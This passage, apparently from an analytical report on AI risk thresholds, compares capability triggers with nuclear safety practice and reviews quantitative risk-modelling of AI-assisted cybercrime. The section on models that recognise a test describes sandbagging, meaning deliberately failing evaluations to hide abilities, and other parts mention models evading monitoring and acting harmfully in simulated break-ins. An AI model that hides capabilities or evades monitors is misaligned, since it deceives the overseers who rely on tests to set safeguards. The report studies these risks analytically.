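A capability threshold also determines when a model needs stronger safeguards, whereas a design-basis accident is a hypothetical serious failure used to test whether safeguards would cope. A closer nuclear equivalent of a capability threshold would be a rule that every reactor above a certain power needs a containment building. Such a rule might be sensible, but it would not show that any particular building was strong enough.

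A developer could write its own version of a design-basis accident. It might assume that a biology graduate spends 200 hours trying to get a protocol for a pathogen, already knows a way around the model's refusals, and can open new accounts. Following the single-failure criterion, the developer would also assume that either the output filter or the account monitoring had failed, whichever mattered more. It would then have to show that the remaining safeguards would stop the graduate, but it wouldn't need to estimate how many such people exist.

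This would be a more demanding test than a capability threshold, but it could fail the way the nuclear list did. Someone might collect harmless-looking pieces of the protocol from several companies' models over a few months without setting off the safeguards designed for the listed attack. Anthropic's hacking exercises also went wrong through an unplanned combination, and the false assurance that the models had no internet access had much the same effect as the misleading light at Three Mile Island.

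A design-basis limit can also be too low. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had defences against a tsunami of about six metres. In 2008, calculations for the plant's operator suggested that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, and managers asked for further study. In March 2011 a wave of about 14 metres flooded the emergency generators, and three cores melted. The original assumption was traceable, but traceability only helps if somebody has the authority and the will to act when new evidence contradicts the assumption.

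American nuclear companies could not revise their own limits, because the Atomic Energy Commission set them and reviewed the calculations. The commission's independence was in doubt because it also had to promote nuclear power. Congress split the two roles in 1974 and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most AI developers still write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean, while also selling the model.

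### Attackers, new models and missing failure data

Much of the arithmetic in a reactor assessment is unreliable for deliberate attacks. It often treats failures as independent unless analysts have found a shared cause, but an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and account monitoring catches 99% of the people who make them. If the two were independent, one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. But people skilled enough to beat the filter are probably also good at avoiding the monitoring. If everyone who beat the filter also avoided the monitoring, one attempt in 100 would succeed.

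Nuclear regulators respond to this problem with another fixed trigger. The NRC's *design-basis threat* describes the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, including trained people who are willing to die and may have help from an insider. Mock attackers test the guards at least once every three years. The rule does not depend on an estimated frequency of attack. Syfert's *Licensing-basis events*, a copy of the relevant text of Part 53, lists malfunctions, human errors and hazards at or outside the plant as causes of accidents, but does not list attackers.

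Even without an estimate of the probability of attack, nuclear practice requires more than most capability thresholds do, because the regulator specifies the attacker and somebody regularly tests the defence. The Carnegie Endowment primer proposes that even a determined user must reliably fail to get dangerous advice. That standard could become a similar rule if somebody specified the user's skill, time and resources.

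Reactors also change much more slowly than AI models. The NRC expects a risk assessment to represent the plant as built and operated, and an update every five years can be enough for most plants. Four new frontier models came out during a single laboratory trial of novices. The 2,200°F cladding limit has been in force for about 50 years, whereas Anthropic revised its AI research threshold several times in less than two years. Part of the reason is that the cladding limit is based on how a known metal behaves, while a capability score depends partly on the prompts, tools and further training that testers happen to try.

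Another real difference is that AI developers are short of failure data. Rasmussen's team could draw on years of experience with pumps and valves, some of it from other industries, and the NRC now has a database of failures that shared a cause. AI developers can count how often a filter misses known attacks, but attackers change their methods. A million copies of a model also don't provide a million independent trials, because they share the same flaws. Developers can allow for shared flaws without any failure data. For example, if a monitor uses the same model as the agent it watches, one trick may defeat both, and under the single-failure criterion that counts as one failure.

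Nuclear engineers can collect data from incidents that stop short of a meltdown. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps, as the operators at Three Mile Island would do 18 months later. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and its operators closed off the leak in time. No clear warning reached the staff at Three Mile Island. In 1979 the NRC set up a programme to study such incidents and estimate how close each one came to damaging a core.

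AI developers could analyse the break-ins of 2026 in the same way and ask what else would have had to go wrong for the damage to be severe. To estimate a rate from its search of past transcripts, Anthropic would also have to know how many of those transcripts gave the model a chance to reach outside systems.

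## The argument that capability is a workable proxy for risk

AI developers have little data on failures, and their main defence of capability thresholds starts from this. If nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, a company should act on what it can measure. In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a kind of harm that has never happened.
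2. A model that cannot help with a harm adds little risk of it.
3. Developers can measure what a model can do before they release it.
4. A fixed trigger is harder to explain away than an estimate.
5. Therefore, a model's capabilities should determine when it needs stronger safeguards.

Most of these claims appear in a 2024 paper by researchers at GovAI and a 2025 brief from the developers' industry body. Both distinguish capability from risk and would give risk estimates a larger role if the estimates became more reliable.

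### A limit on risk and a limit on capability

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper with the same title as the OECD article mentioned earlier, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung define a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable estimated risk that includes both a likelihood and a severity. For example, a company might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. By this definition, what OpenAI called "risk thresholds" in its 2023 framework were capability thresholds, because they did not include a likelihood.

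The paper compares three things that a threshold could measure.

| Measure | Strength and weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Easy to measure early, but a very imperfect proxy for risk | Pick out models that need a closer look |
| Capability | Testable, but still an imperfect proxy | Trigger safeguards |
| Estimated risk | Closest to what matters, but unreliable | Help set capability thresholds and inform decisions |

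Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. They concern the harm itself, so a company is less likely to put effort into a capability that turns out to be harmless. They also allow a company to compare different dangers in a common unit, such as expected deaths. Suppose a company's biology threshold corresponds to a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster, and its hacking threshold to a one in 100 yearly chance of an equally bad one. The company is probably doing too little about hacking, but it can't discover this by comparing test scores. A limit set in advance also obliges the company to act on its estimate, and makes it harder to decide afterwards that the risk was acceptable. A regulator can set such a limit without prescribing particular safeguards, which might soon be out of date.

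The main drawback is the quality of the estimates. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. A company that has to stay below a limit also has a motive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of a biological attack, so that no single assessor controls the total estimate. A regulator would also have to decide which of a general-purpose model's many effects to include and how to value lives. Regulators in established industries disagree widely about how much risk to life is acceptable. In one survey the paper cites, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

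The paper therefore recommends combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company should choose a risk threshold, map the paths from a model's capabilities to harm, and work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that threshold without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on to make decisions. Risk estimates inform those decisions but don't settle them. For instance, if a new model's estimated risk exceeds the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

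The problem with this advice is that if risk estimates are too unreliable for deciding whether to release a model, they may also be too unreliable for setting the threshold. In the fraud example, a regulator allowed one extra success a year. With 200 attempts a year and access for everyone, that permitted an uplift of 1.5×. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 50 to 800, the permitted uplift, and therefore the threshold, could be anywhere from 3× down to about 1.1×.

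It is still worth dealing with at that stage, because a company can set its thresholds before it has a finished model to sell, and outsiders have time to criticise them. In this case they would see that the number of attempts matters a great deal and could look for better data. But these benefits depend on someone doing the derivation. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. They warned that the resulting thresholds can be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have good defences.

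The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes a similar position, but it is not really independent support because it cites the GovAI paper for its account of risk thresholds. It calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk" and capability thresholds "an effective compromise" between measuring computing power and estimating risk. According to the brief, aviation regulators can set numerical limits because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after its release.

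The brief attributes another approach to Meta. The developer starts from an intolerable outcome, writes scenarios in which someone misuses a model to cause it, and tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" one of them. This brings more of the setting into the assessment. But "uniquely" is a weak standard for safety, since a model could make an attack much easier without being the only way to carry it out.

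### Harms without a track record

The premise that nobody can give a reliable probability of harm is hard to dispute for a terrorist attack with a novel pathogen. It is much weaker for fraud and ordinary hacking, because police forces, insurers and companies record many cases every year. A developer who uses the premise to avoid estimating any risk from AI is generalising from the hardest cases.

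A poor estimate can also be good enough for a particular decision. Suppose the acceptable yearly chance of a disaster is one in a million, and experts' estimates for a model without safeguards range from one in 1,000 to one in ten. The estimates differ by a factor of 100, but all of them are high enough that the model needs safeguards. The disagreement matters more when deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

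Capability thresholds also depend on rough estimates of risk. In its report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum describes how developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose "intolerable levels of risk" without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Calling this risk intolerable requires some judgement about how likely and how severe the harm would be. Developers therefore have to estimate risk even though probabilities are hard to estimate and precise figures should be distrusted.

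### Modest abilities and combined effects

The claim that a model adds little risk if it can't help is almost self-evident when applied to a single kind of help. If a model can't give useful advice on making a pathogen, a criminal gains nothing by asking for it. But the model could still increase the number of attempts if people wrongly believed it would help.

A developer that tests abilities separately may also miss their combined effect. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and an attacker without a model has a 50% chance of completing each one. The attack then succeeds about 3.1% of the time. If a model raises the chance at every step to 65%, the attack succeeds about 11.6% of the time. That is an uplift of 3.7×, but the uplift at each step is only 1.3×, which would not trigger a threshold of 2×. The steps may also fall into different areas of a safety framework. One might require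 persuading a supplier, another breaking into a computer, and a third planning laboratory work.

American regulators dealt with a similar problem in rocket launches. They used to limit the risk from falling debris, toxic gas and the blast to 30 in a million each. Koessler and colleagues report that in 2016 the regulators replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An operator could then accept more risk from one danger if it reduced another enough to keep the total within the limit. Capability thresholds in separate areas don't limit total risk in this way.

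In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may fill gaps in its abilities during use. Models can learn a skill from instructions or examples in a conversation, without further training. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task in testing might therefore complete the whole task once a user supplies the right documents. Uplift trials that cover a complete task are more likely to detect this than a set of short tests.

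Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a model less capable than a skilled person could still make new kinds of attack possible by automating them. A model that succeeds in only one fraud attempt in 1,000 would still succeed about 1,000 times if it could cheaply make a million attempts. A threshold based on matching an expert would miss this risk unless the test also measured speed and cost.

The premise also gives no guidance about a model that has passed a threshold, so the developer needs another argument for releasing it, usually that its safeguards are strong enough. Developers will have to rely on that argument more often as it becomes harder to rule out that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic already found this difficult in February 2026.

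### Lower and upper bounds on capability

The strongest objection to the premise that developers can measure capability comes from Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Passing a test gives a *lower bound* on a model's ability, because it proves that the model can do at least that much. To rule out a danger, the developer needs an *upper bound*, a level of ability that the model does not exceed. A failed test doesn't provide one, because the testers may not have brought out the model's best performance.

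The main example is a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data into parts of a computer's memory that should be off limits. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of them. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. A developer with a threshold of 50% would have wrongly ruled out the capability after the first test.

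More recent evidence also suggests that training after the first stage, called pretraining, can add a great deal to what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 have almost the same *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index and o3 scored 149. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can do some of this later training themselves, and tests from before the release may no longer apply.

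How much this matters depends on who would use the ability. To assess misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help from the model. Testers may have versions without safety training, permission to train the model for the dangerous task, and more time. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could work in these conditions, although they thought the tests of 2024 very likely missed important threats or abilities. Testers lose most of their advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, and they may have little advantage over a well-funded state even before that. If the danger is that a model acts on its own, testers would have to be as good as the model at using its abilities.

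If several skilled teams spend weeks trying to get a weak model through a much easier version of a dangerous task, and all of them fail, that is good evidence that the model can't do the harder one. Barnett and Thiergart therefore go too far when they write that a failed test is not strong evidence of inability. The evidence falls short of absolute proof, but engineers don't have absolute proof that a bridge will stand either. The buffer overflow result shows that the original testers had not tried hard enough, since they needed only better tools to find the ability. Still, there is no standard for how hard testers must try, and a developer eager to release a model has a reason to stop early.

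Measuring capability before release can also come too late. Developers hope that a dangerous ability will follow a milder *precursor* that regular tests can detect. Barnett and Thiergart reply that the gap between the two may be shorter than the interval between tests, or that one change in training could produce both at once. A model can also cause harm while its developer is still training, testing or using it internally, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

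Specialists also doubt that the tests are good enough for the decisions that depend on them. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations "are not on track for the role they are expected to play". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". METR had extensive access to private evidence when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

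### Models that recognise a test

A model may also fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that recognises a hacking test and performs badly so that its developer will adopt weak security. Extra testing is less effective at ruling out sandbagging than at ruling out ordinary mistakes by the testers.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. If it does, each test has a 90% chance of revealing it, provided the model tries. A model without the ability always fails. The table shows the chance that the model has the ability despite failing every test.

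| Failed tests | If a capable model always tries | If there is a 10% chance that a capable model hides its ability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| Two | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Very many | Almost 0 | 2.4% |

If the model always tries, independent tests soon remove nearly all the doubt. In the last column they don't, because a model that hides its ability in one test will hide it in all of them. The developer would also need a way to detect that a model is holding back, or some other different kind of evidence. The figures are invented, and even the middle column is optimistic because real tests often share weaknesses.

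Developers can try to prevent sandbagging by training a model on the task until it performs as well as it can. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work when people can supply good examples, such as attacks on known software flaws. It doesn't work for abilities that no human has, because nobody can write the examples.

Recognising a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as less. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 break-in, the later models acted harmfully only after recognising the simulation, and they might have been more careful on a real network.

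Sandbagging is probably less of a problem when assessing misuse than when assessing a model's own conduct. A model that hides an ability from testers may hide it from criminals too. The danger is a model that can tell them apart, and so fails the developer's test but helps a criminal who looks like an ordinary user. Doing this consistently presumably takes considerable ability, so tests that rule out a danger should be more trustworthy for weak models than for strong ones.

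### Explaining away a fixed trigger

Koessler and colleagues worry that companies will lower their risk estimates to stay within a limit. But a company can also avoid crossing a capability threshold by testing less thoroughly, choosing a harder test, or redefining the threshold. Anthropic's fixed numbers constrained it less than they seemed to. It revised its AI research threshold several times, and it strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 even though its limit on uplift did not require this.

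The strengths and weaknesses of a fixed trigger are clearer in the AI companies' recent argument about pacing. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. A lower loss means better predictions, so a limit on pretraining loss would forbid developers to train models with a loss below a set value.

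In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but prefer other ways to slow development. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. They think a perplexity limit is harder to game than a promise to write a satisfactory safety case, because perplexity is a concrete measurement. But they add that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so appear less capable than it was.

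In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes loss as one useful measure but cautions that it covers only the first stage of training, and that companies get different figures when they divide up text differently or use different data. OpenAI reported similar losses for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

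Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss does not capture progress from *reinforcement learning*, the later training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Developers can also game it, and limiting it could push them towards more reinforcement learning. Faisal cites figures from Kaplan's post that illustrate the first drawback.

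| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A company could obey the rule and still make large advances.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Kaplan thinks the shift towards reinforcement learning may increase the risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

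Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These three additional measures are more closely related to danger than loss is, but none estimates how likely or how severe a harm would be. Kaplan's criticism of loss also applies to some extent to capability scores, because models with the same abilities can pose very different risks, just as models with the same loss can have very different abilities.

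A trigger is probably hardest to explain away when its definition leaves little room for judgement, outsiders can repeat the measurement, and the developer can't change the result without changing the danger. Pretraining loss is precisely defined, but a developer can change it without changing the danger. A threshold such as "significant help to novices" is more closely tied to the danger but leaves a lot to judgement. A published risk limit could also be hard to explain away if outsiders could check the risk estimate.

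### Deciding under deep uncertainty

Planners speak of *deep uncertainty* when experts can't agree on how a system works or on the probabilities of outcomes. A water company faces it when building a reservoir that has to last for decades in a changing climate. Developers treat the lack of reliable probabilities as a reason to use capability thresholds, but there are also decision methods designed for deep uncertainty.

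In *robust decision making*, which researchers at RAND developed, the analyst starts with a proposed plan and lists the things nobody can predict, with a wide range of values for each. The analyst calculates how the plan would perform under many combinations of these values, looks for the conditions in which it fails, and then changes the plan or compares it with others. The aim is a plan that performs acceptably in most plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

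A simpler method is to minimise the largest *regret*, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have in the same future. Suppose a developer has three options for a new model and considers three futures, which differ in how many attackers there are and how much the model helps them. The invented figures below are losses in millions of dollars, including harm, the cost of safeguards and the benefits people miss if the developer doesn't release the model.

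| Option | Mild future | Moderate future | Severe future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards | 10 | 200 | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Strong safeguards | 60 | 80 | 900 | 400 |
| No release | 500 | 500 | 500 | 490 |

Strong safeguards have the smallest maximum regret, and the developer can work this out without assigning probabilities to the futures. But if the safeguards worked less well, so that the loss in the severe future were 1,200 instead of 900, their maximum regret would be 700, and holding the model back would be the better choice. The developer therefore has good reason to study how the safeguards would perform under heavy attack.

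The analyst can also calculate the probability at which the decision would change. If only the mild and severe futures were possible, strong safeguards would have a lower expected loss than ordinary ones whenever the chance of the severe future was above about 1.2%. Experts who disagree about whether that chance is 5% or 40% could therefore still choose the strong safeguards.

These methods need more information than a capability test provides. Somebody has to decide which futures to include, then estimate the damage in each, the cost of the safeguards and how well they work. A company could make a risky plan look robust by leaving out the worst future. The regret rule is also sensitive to extreme cases, so an implausible disaster could dominate the decision.

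Capability triggers can be one part of a robust plan. Planners who can't predict the future often choose *signposts*, which are observations that will lead them to make changes they agreed in advance. A water company might start building a second reservoir once demand reaches a certain level. Similarly, a developer can agree to strengthen its safeguards when a model passes a test, whether that happens next month or in five years. The plan can therefore work even if people disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

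It does not make the plan robust to weak tests, failing safeguards or a sudden increase in attackers. To cover those, the developer would have to check how its trigger would perform in scenarios where the test misses the ability or attackers get past the safeguards more often than expected. The developer might respond by acting at a lower score or adding a second layer of protection. It could also choose signposts outside the laboratory, such as a rise in attempted misuse or a serious near miss, since either could require stronger safeguards even if the model's score had not changed.

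## Methods for turning test results into risk estimates

Even a robust plan needs rough estimates of how many people will attack, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do. Since 2025, several groups have tried to estimate these numbers for AI, using capability tests as one input. They build a *risk model*, which lays out the steps from an AI model's ability to a particular harm and gives an estimate, with a range, for each step.

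Much of this work comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out its general scheme, which has four components adapted from older industries: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The paper gives risk modelling an important place but does not explain in detail how to produce the estimates. SaferAI's later papers supply a method and apply it to cybercrime.

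### Building a risk model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start by choosing a scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep only those that are realistic, common in past records and likely to get worse with AI. In one scenario, a mid-level criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in its public-facing software, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom.

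The analyst then splits the scenario into the terms of the basic risk equation: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. SaferAI breaks down the chance of success in the most detail, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. A tactic counts as a stage only if failing at it would end the attack. Experts estimate the chance of success at each stage, assuming the attacker has completed the one before.

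Some stages can be completed in more than one way. Suppose a group can try both a phishing email, which works 20% of the time, and a software flaw, which works 25% of the time. If the two outcomes are independent, the group gets in 40% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.75). If it then has a 50% chance of taking control of the network, it completes both stages 20% of the time.

The analyst next sets a baseline for each stage, which is its value when attackers get no useful help from AI. The baseline is drawn from incident reports, industry data and case studies, and an expert reviews it. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person. The data also have gaps because criminals rarely publicise failed attacks and some victims don't disclose attacks.

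Researchers then have to link the baseline to a test. For its cyber models, SaferAI used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked about five levels. For each stage and level, they asked experts how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model would be to complete the stage if a task at that level were the hardest the model could solve.

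Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again. This is a variant of the *Delphi method*, which RAND developed in the 1950s.

Finally, a computer combines the answers by *Monte Carlo simulation*. In each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every stage from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. The spread of results over many runs shows how uncertain the loss is. The computer uses one expert per run because an expert who is pessimistic about one stage may be pessimistic about the others too, and mixing experts within a run would hide this.

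### Two groups of experts and one stage of an attack

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tested expert elicitation on one stage of a cyberattack. In their scenario, criminals use targeted phishing emails to get into a large American company. The experts estimated the chance that the criminals would then develop and deploy working malware. Professional forecasters had put that chance at 25% without AI.

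The researchers invited 20 experts. Seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two of them for misreading a question. The other five experts' answers implied that the AI models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve Cybench's hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. AI has improved so much since then that the second range is probably more relevant now.

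The experts worked in two groups that gave very different estimates, which can't be seen from the range alone. For the hardest task in the study, the three experts in one group put the criminals' chances with AI at 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other group both answered 38%. The first group therefore thought AI would add 45 to 50 percentage points to the criminals' chances, and the second thought it would add 13.

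The question fixed what the AI could do, so the two groups disagreed only about how much that would help criminals. The first group thought many criminals have limited technical skill and would benefit greatly from a model that could solve such hard puzzles. The second thought that real malware work is much messier than a puzzle and that few criminals know how to use a model well. An uplift trial might settle this where more puzzles would not, and Murray and colleagues recommend running more of these trials.

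Discussion may also have widened the gap between the groups. On the second-hardest task, one expert moved from 40% to 55% after seeing that the other two had answered 55% and 60%. With so few people, it is hard to tell whether the groups differed because the field has two schools of thought or because discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

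*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the full method to nine scenarios: phishing by amateurs, data theft, the sale of stolen access, attacks that knock services offline, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage by states.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They provided estimates only for the small-company ransomware model, which had ten factors at five levels of difficulty and so required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight models, the researchers used simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 told to answer as five different specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

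With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated yearly loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. The estimate fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought the tools of the time might hinder skilled attackers, which explains part of the fall.

The rest came from how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty. Suppose that, at baseline, an attack usually causes about $1 million in damage but occasionally causes $50 million. If an expert replaces this with a narrow range around $1 million, the average falls, even though nobody has argued that AI makes the expensive attacks rarer. Murray and colleagues found this narrowing in several scenarios. Someone who saw only the final figure might have concluded that AI was making companies safer.

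In the small-company model, human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average. For numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower than the humans', and the resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The human experts also disagreed among themselves, and a few very high values pulled their average above the middle half of the results.

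Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but think the models can help people prioritize risks. They assumed that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond. The models therefore estimate the risk from a capability before safeguards, and a developer would need to add a stage that estimates the chance of an attacker getting past the safeguards.

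### Simulated experts

Human panels are slow. SaferAI's method can take each expert up to a month of part-time work for one risk model, and by then a developer may have a new AI model. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the small-company ransomware study with two panels of simulated experts. Each panel took about 11 minutes. The one using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 cost $11, and the one using Claude Opus 4.1 cost $76.

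Both panels stayed close to the human experts on probabilities but not on counts. The table shows the median answers for an AI model that can solve the hardest tasks. Multiplying medians gives only a rough total.

| Source | Criminal groups | Attempts per group each year | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 panel | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
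| Claude Opus 4.1 panel | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The two simulated panels' estimates differ by a factor of 6.5 for the number of groups and 2.9 for attempts, or about 19 combined. Both panels gave similar reasons, such as law enforcement and a saturated criminal market, and Lorenz and Fritz could not explain the gap from what the panels wrote. SaferAI's simulated experts had given lower estimates than the humans, so the direction of the error seems to depend on which AI model plays the experts.

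Lorenz and Fritz did find the cause of another disagreement. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The human experts estimated the payment from victims who pay. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel instead started from 30% of $550,000, or about $165,000. In the Claude panel, the discussion round, which is supposed to correct mistakes, made this one worse: the one expert that had read the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing the others' average. When the researchers reworded the question, all the simulated experts started near $550,000.

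The panels also predicted AI agents' scores on hacking tests well, with an average error of about five percentage points. But researchers can check those predictions against known results, which they can't do for the number of criminal groups in a hypothetical future. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, adds that the method is somewhat circular because it uses AI systems to judge the danger from AI systems.

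### Risk bands and harms without records

The method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) starts earlier, with a systematic search for hazards. Assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect. They consider harm from incompetence as well as competence, so the search could identify risks such as a chatbot-sized model giving a water supply the wrong dose of chemicals. They trace how the system could lead to harm, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, and use a workbook to record their assumptions.

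For likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying three probabilities:

*chance of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it × chance that the misuse causes harm*

If the three probabilities were 90%, 1% and 10%, their product would be 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. The assessor puts the likelihood in a broad band, such as between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, instead of reporting that number, and combines the band with a severity level to place the risk on a ten-level scale. Capability tests mainly inform the first probability. Once a model has clearly passed a test, that probability is close to 100%, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the other two.

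Bands that each span about a factor of ten suit the evidence better than exact percentages, because a tenfold disagreement moves an estimate by only about one band. The search for hazards can produce far more scenarios than anyone has time to assess. SaferAI's short list is easier to finish and to criticise for what it omits.

Biological attacks are harder to model than cybercrime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on hacking can draw on decades of incidents, while experts on biological attacks have no comparable database and must reason about events that have not happened. It recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence, as well as people who can interpret the tests.

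*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes replacing some of this judgement with data. Researchers would use past uplift trials to train a statistical model that predicts the uplift from a new AI model's test scores. They would run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. This could save a lot of time, but the predictions would have the same weaknesses as the trials. A statistical model trained on computer tasks would probably overestimate the help that novices get in a laboratory.

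Other researchers skip the stages and ask experts to estimate the outcome directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years. Such a survey can help governments compare risks, but a developer can't tell from it how much a new model's test score should change the estimates.

Nuclear engineers also rely on expert judgement, so relying on it doesn't by itself disqualify these methods. Lorenz and Fritz cite a 1990 study of five American nuclear plants in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. The main difference is that the nuclear study took much more effort, as the most detailed human estimates for SaferAI's models came from nine people.

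### Where the estimates can go wrong

Most risk models describe a single point in time, so they can become outdated as attackers change their methods. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to steal and encrypt its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it. A model with a separate stage for encryption would be out of date for this group. Defenders also adapt. Analysts can add defences to a model, but according to Jackson and colleagues, standard versions of the networks used for this cannot contain loops, so they can't directly show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

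Stages also affect each other. Estimating each stage on the assumption that the attacker passed the previous one accounts for some of this, but SaferAI's models do not link the number of attackers to their chance of success. If AI doubled the chance of success and this attracted twice as many attackers, successful attacks would rise fourfold. An expert who considered the two separately might predict only a doubling. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. Experts would struggle to estimate the relationship for every pair.

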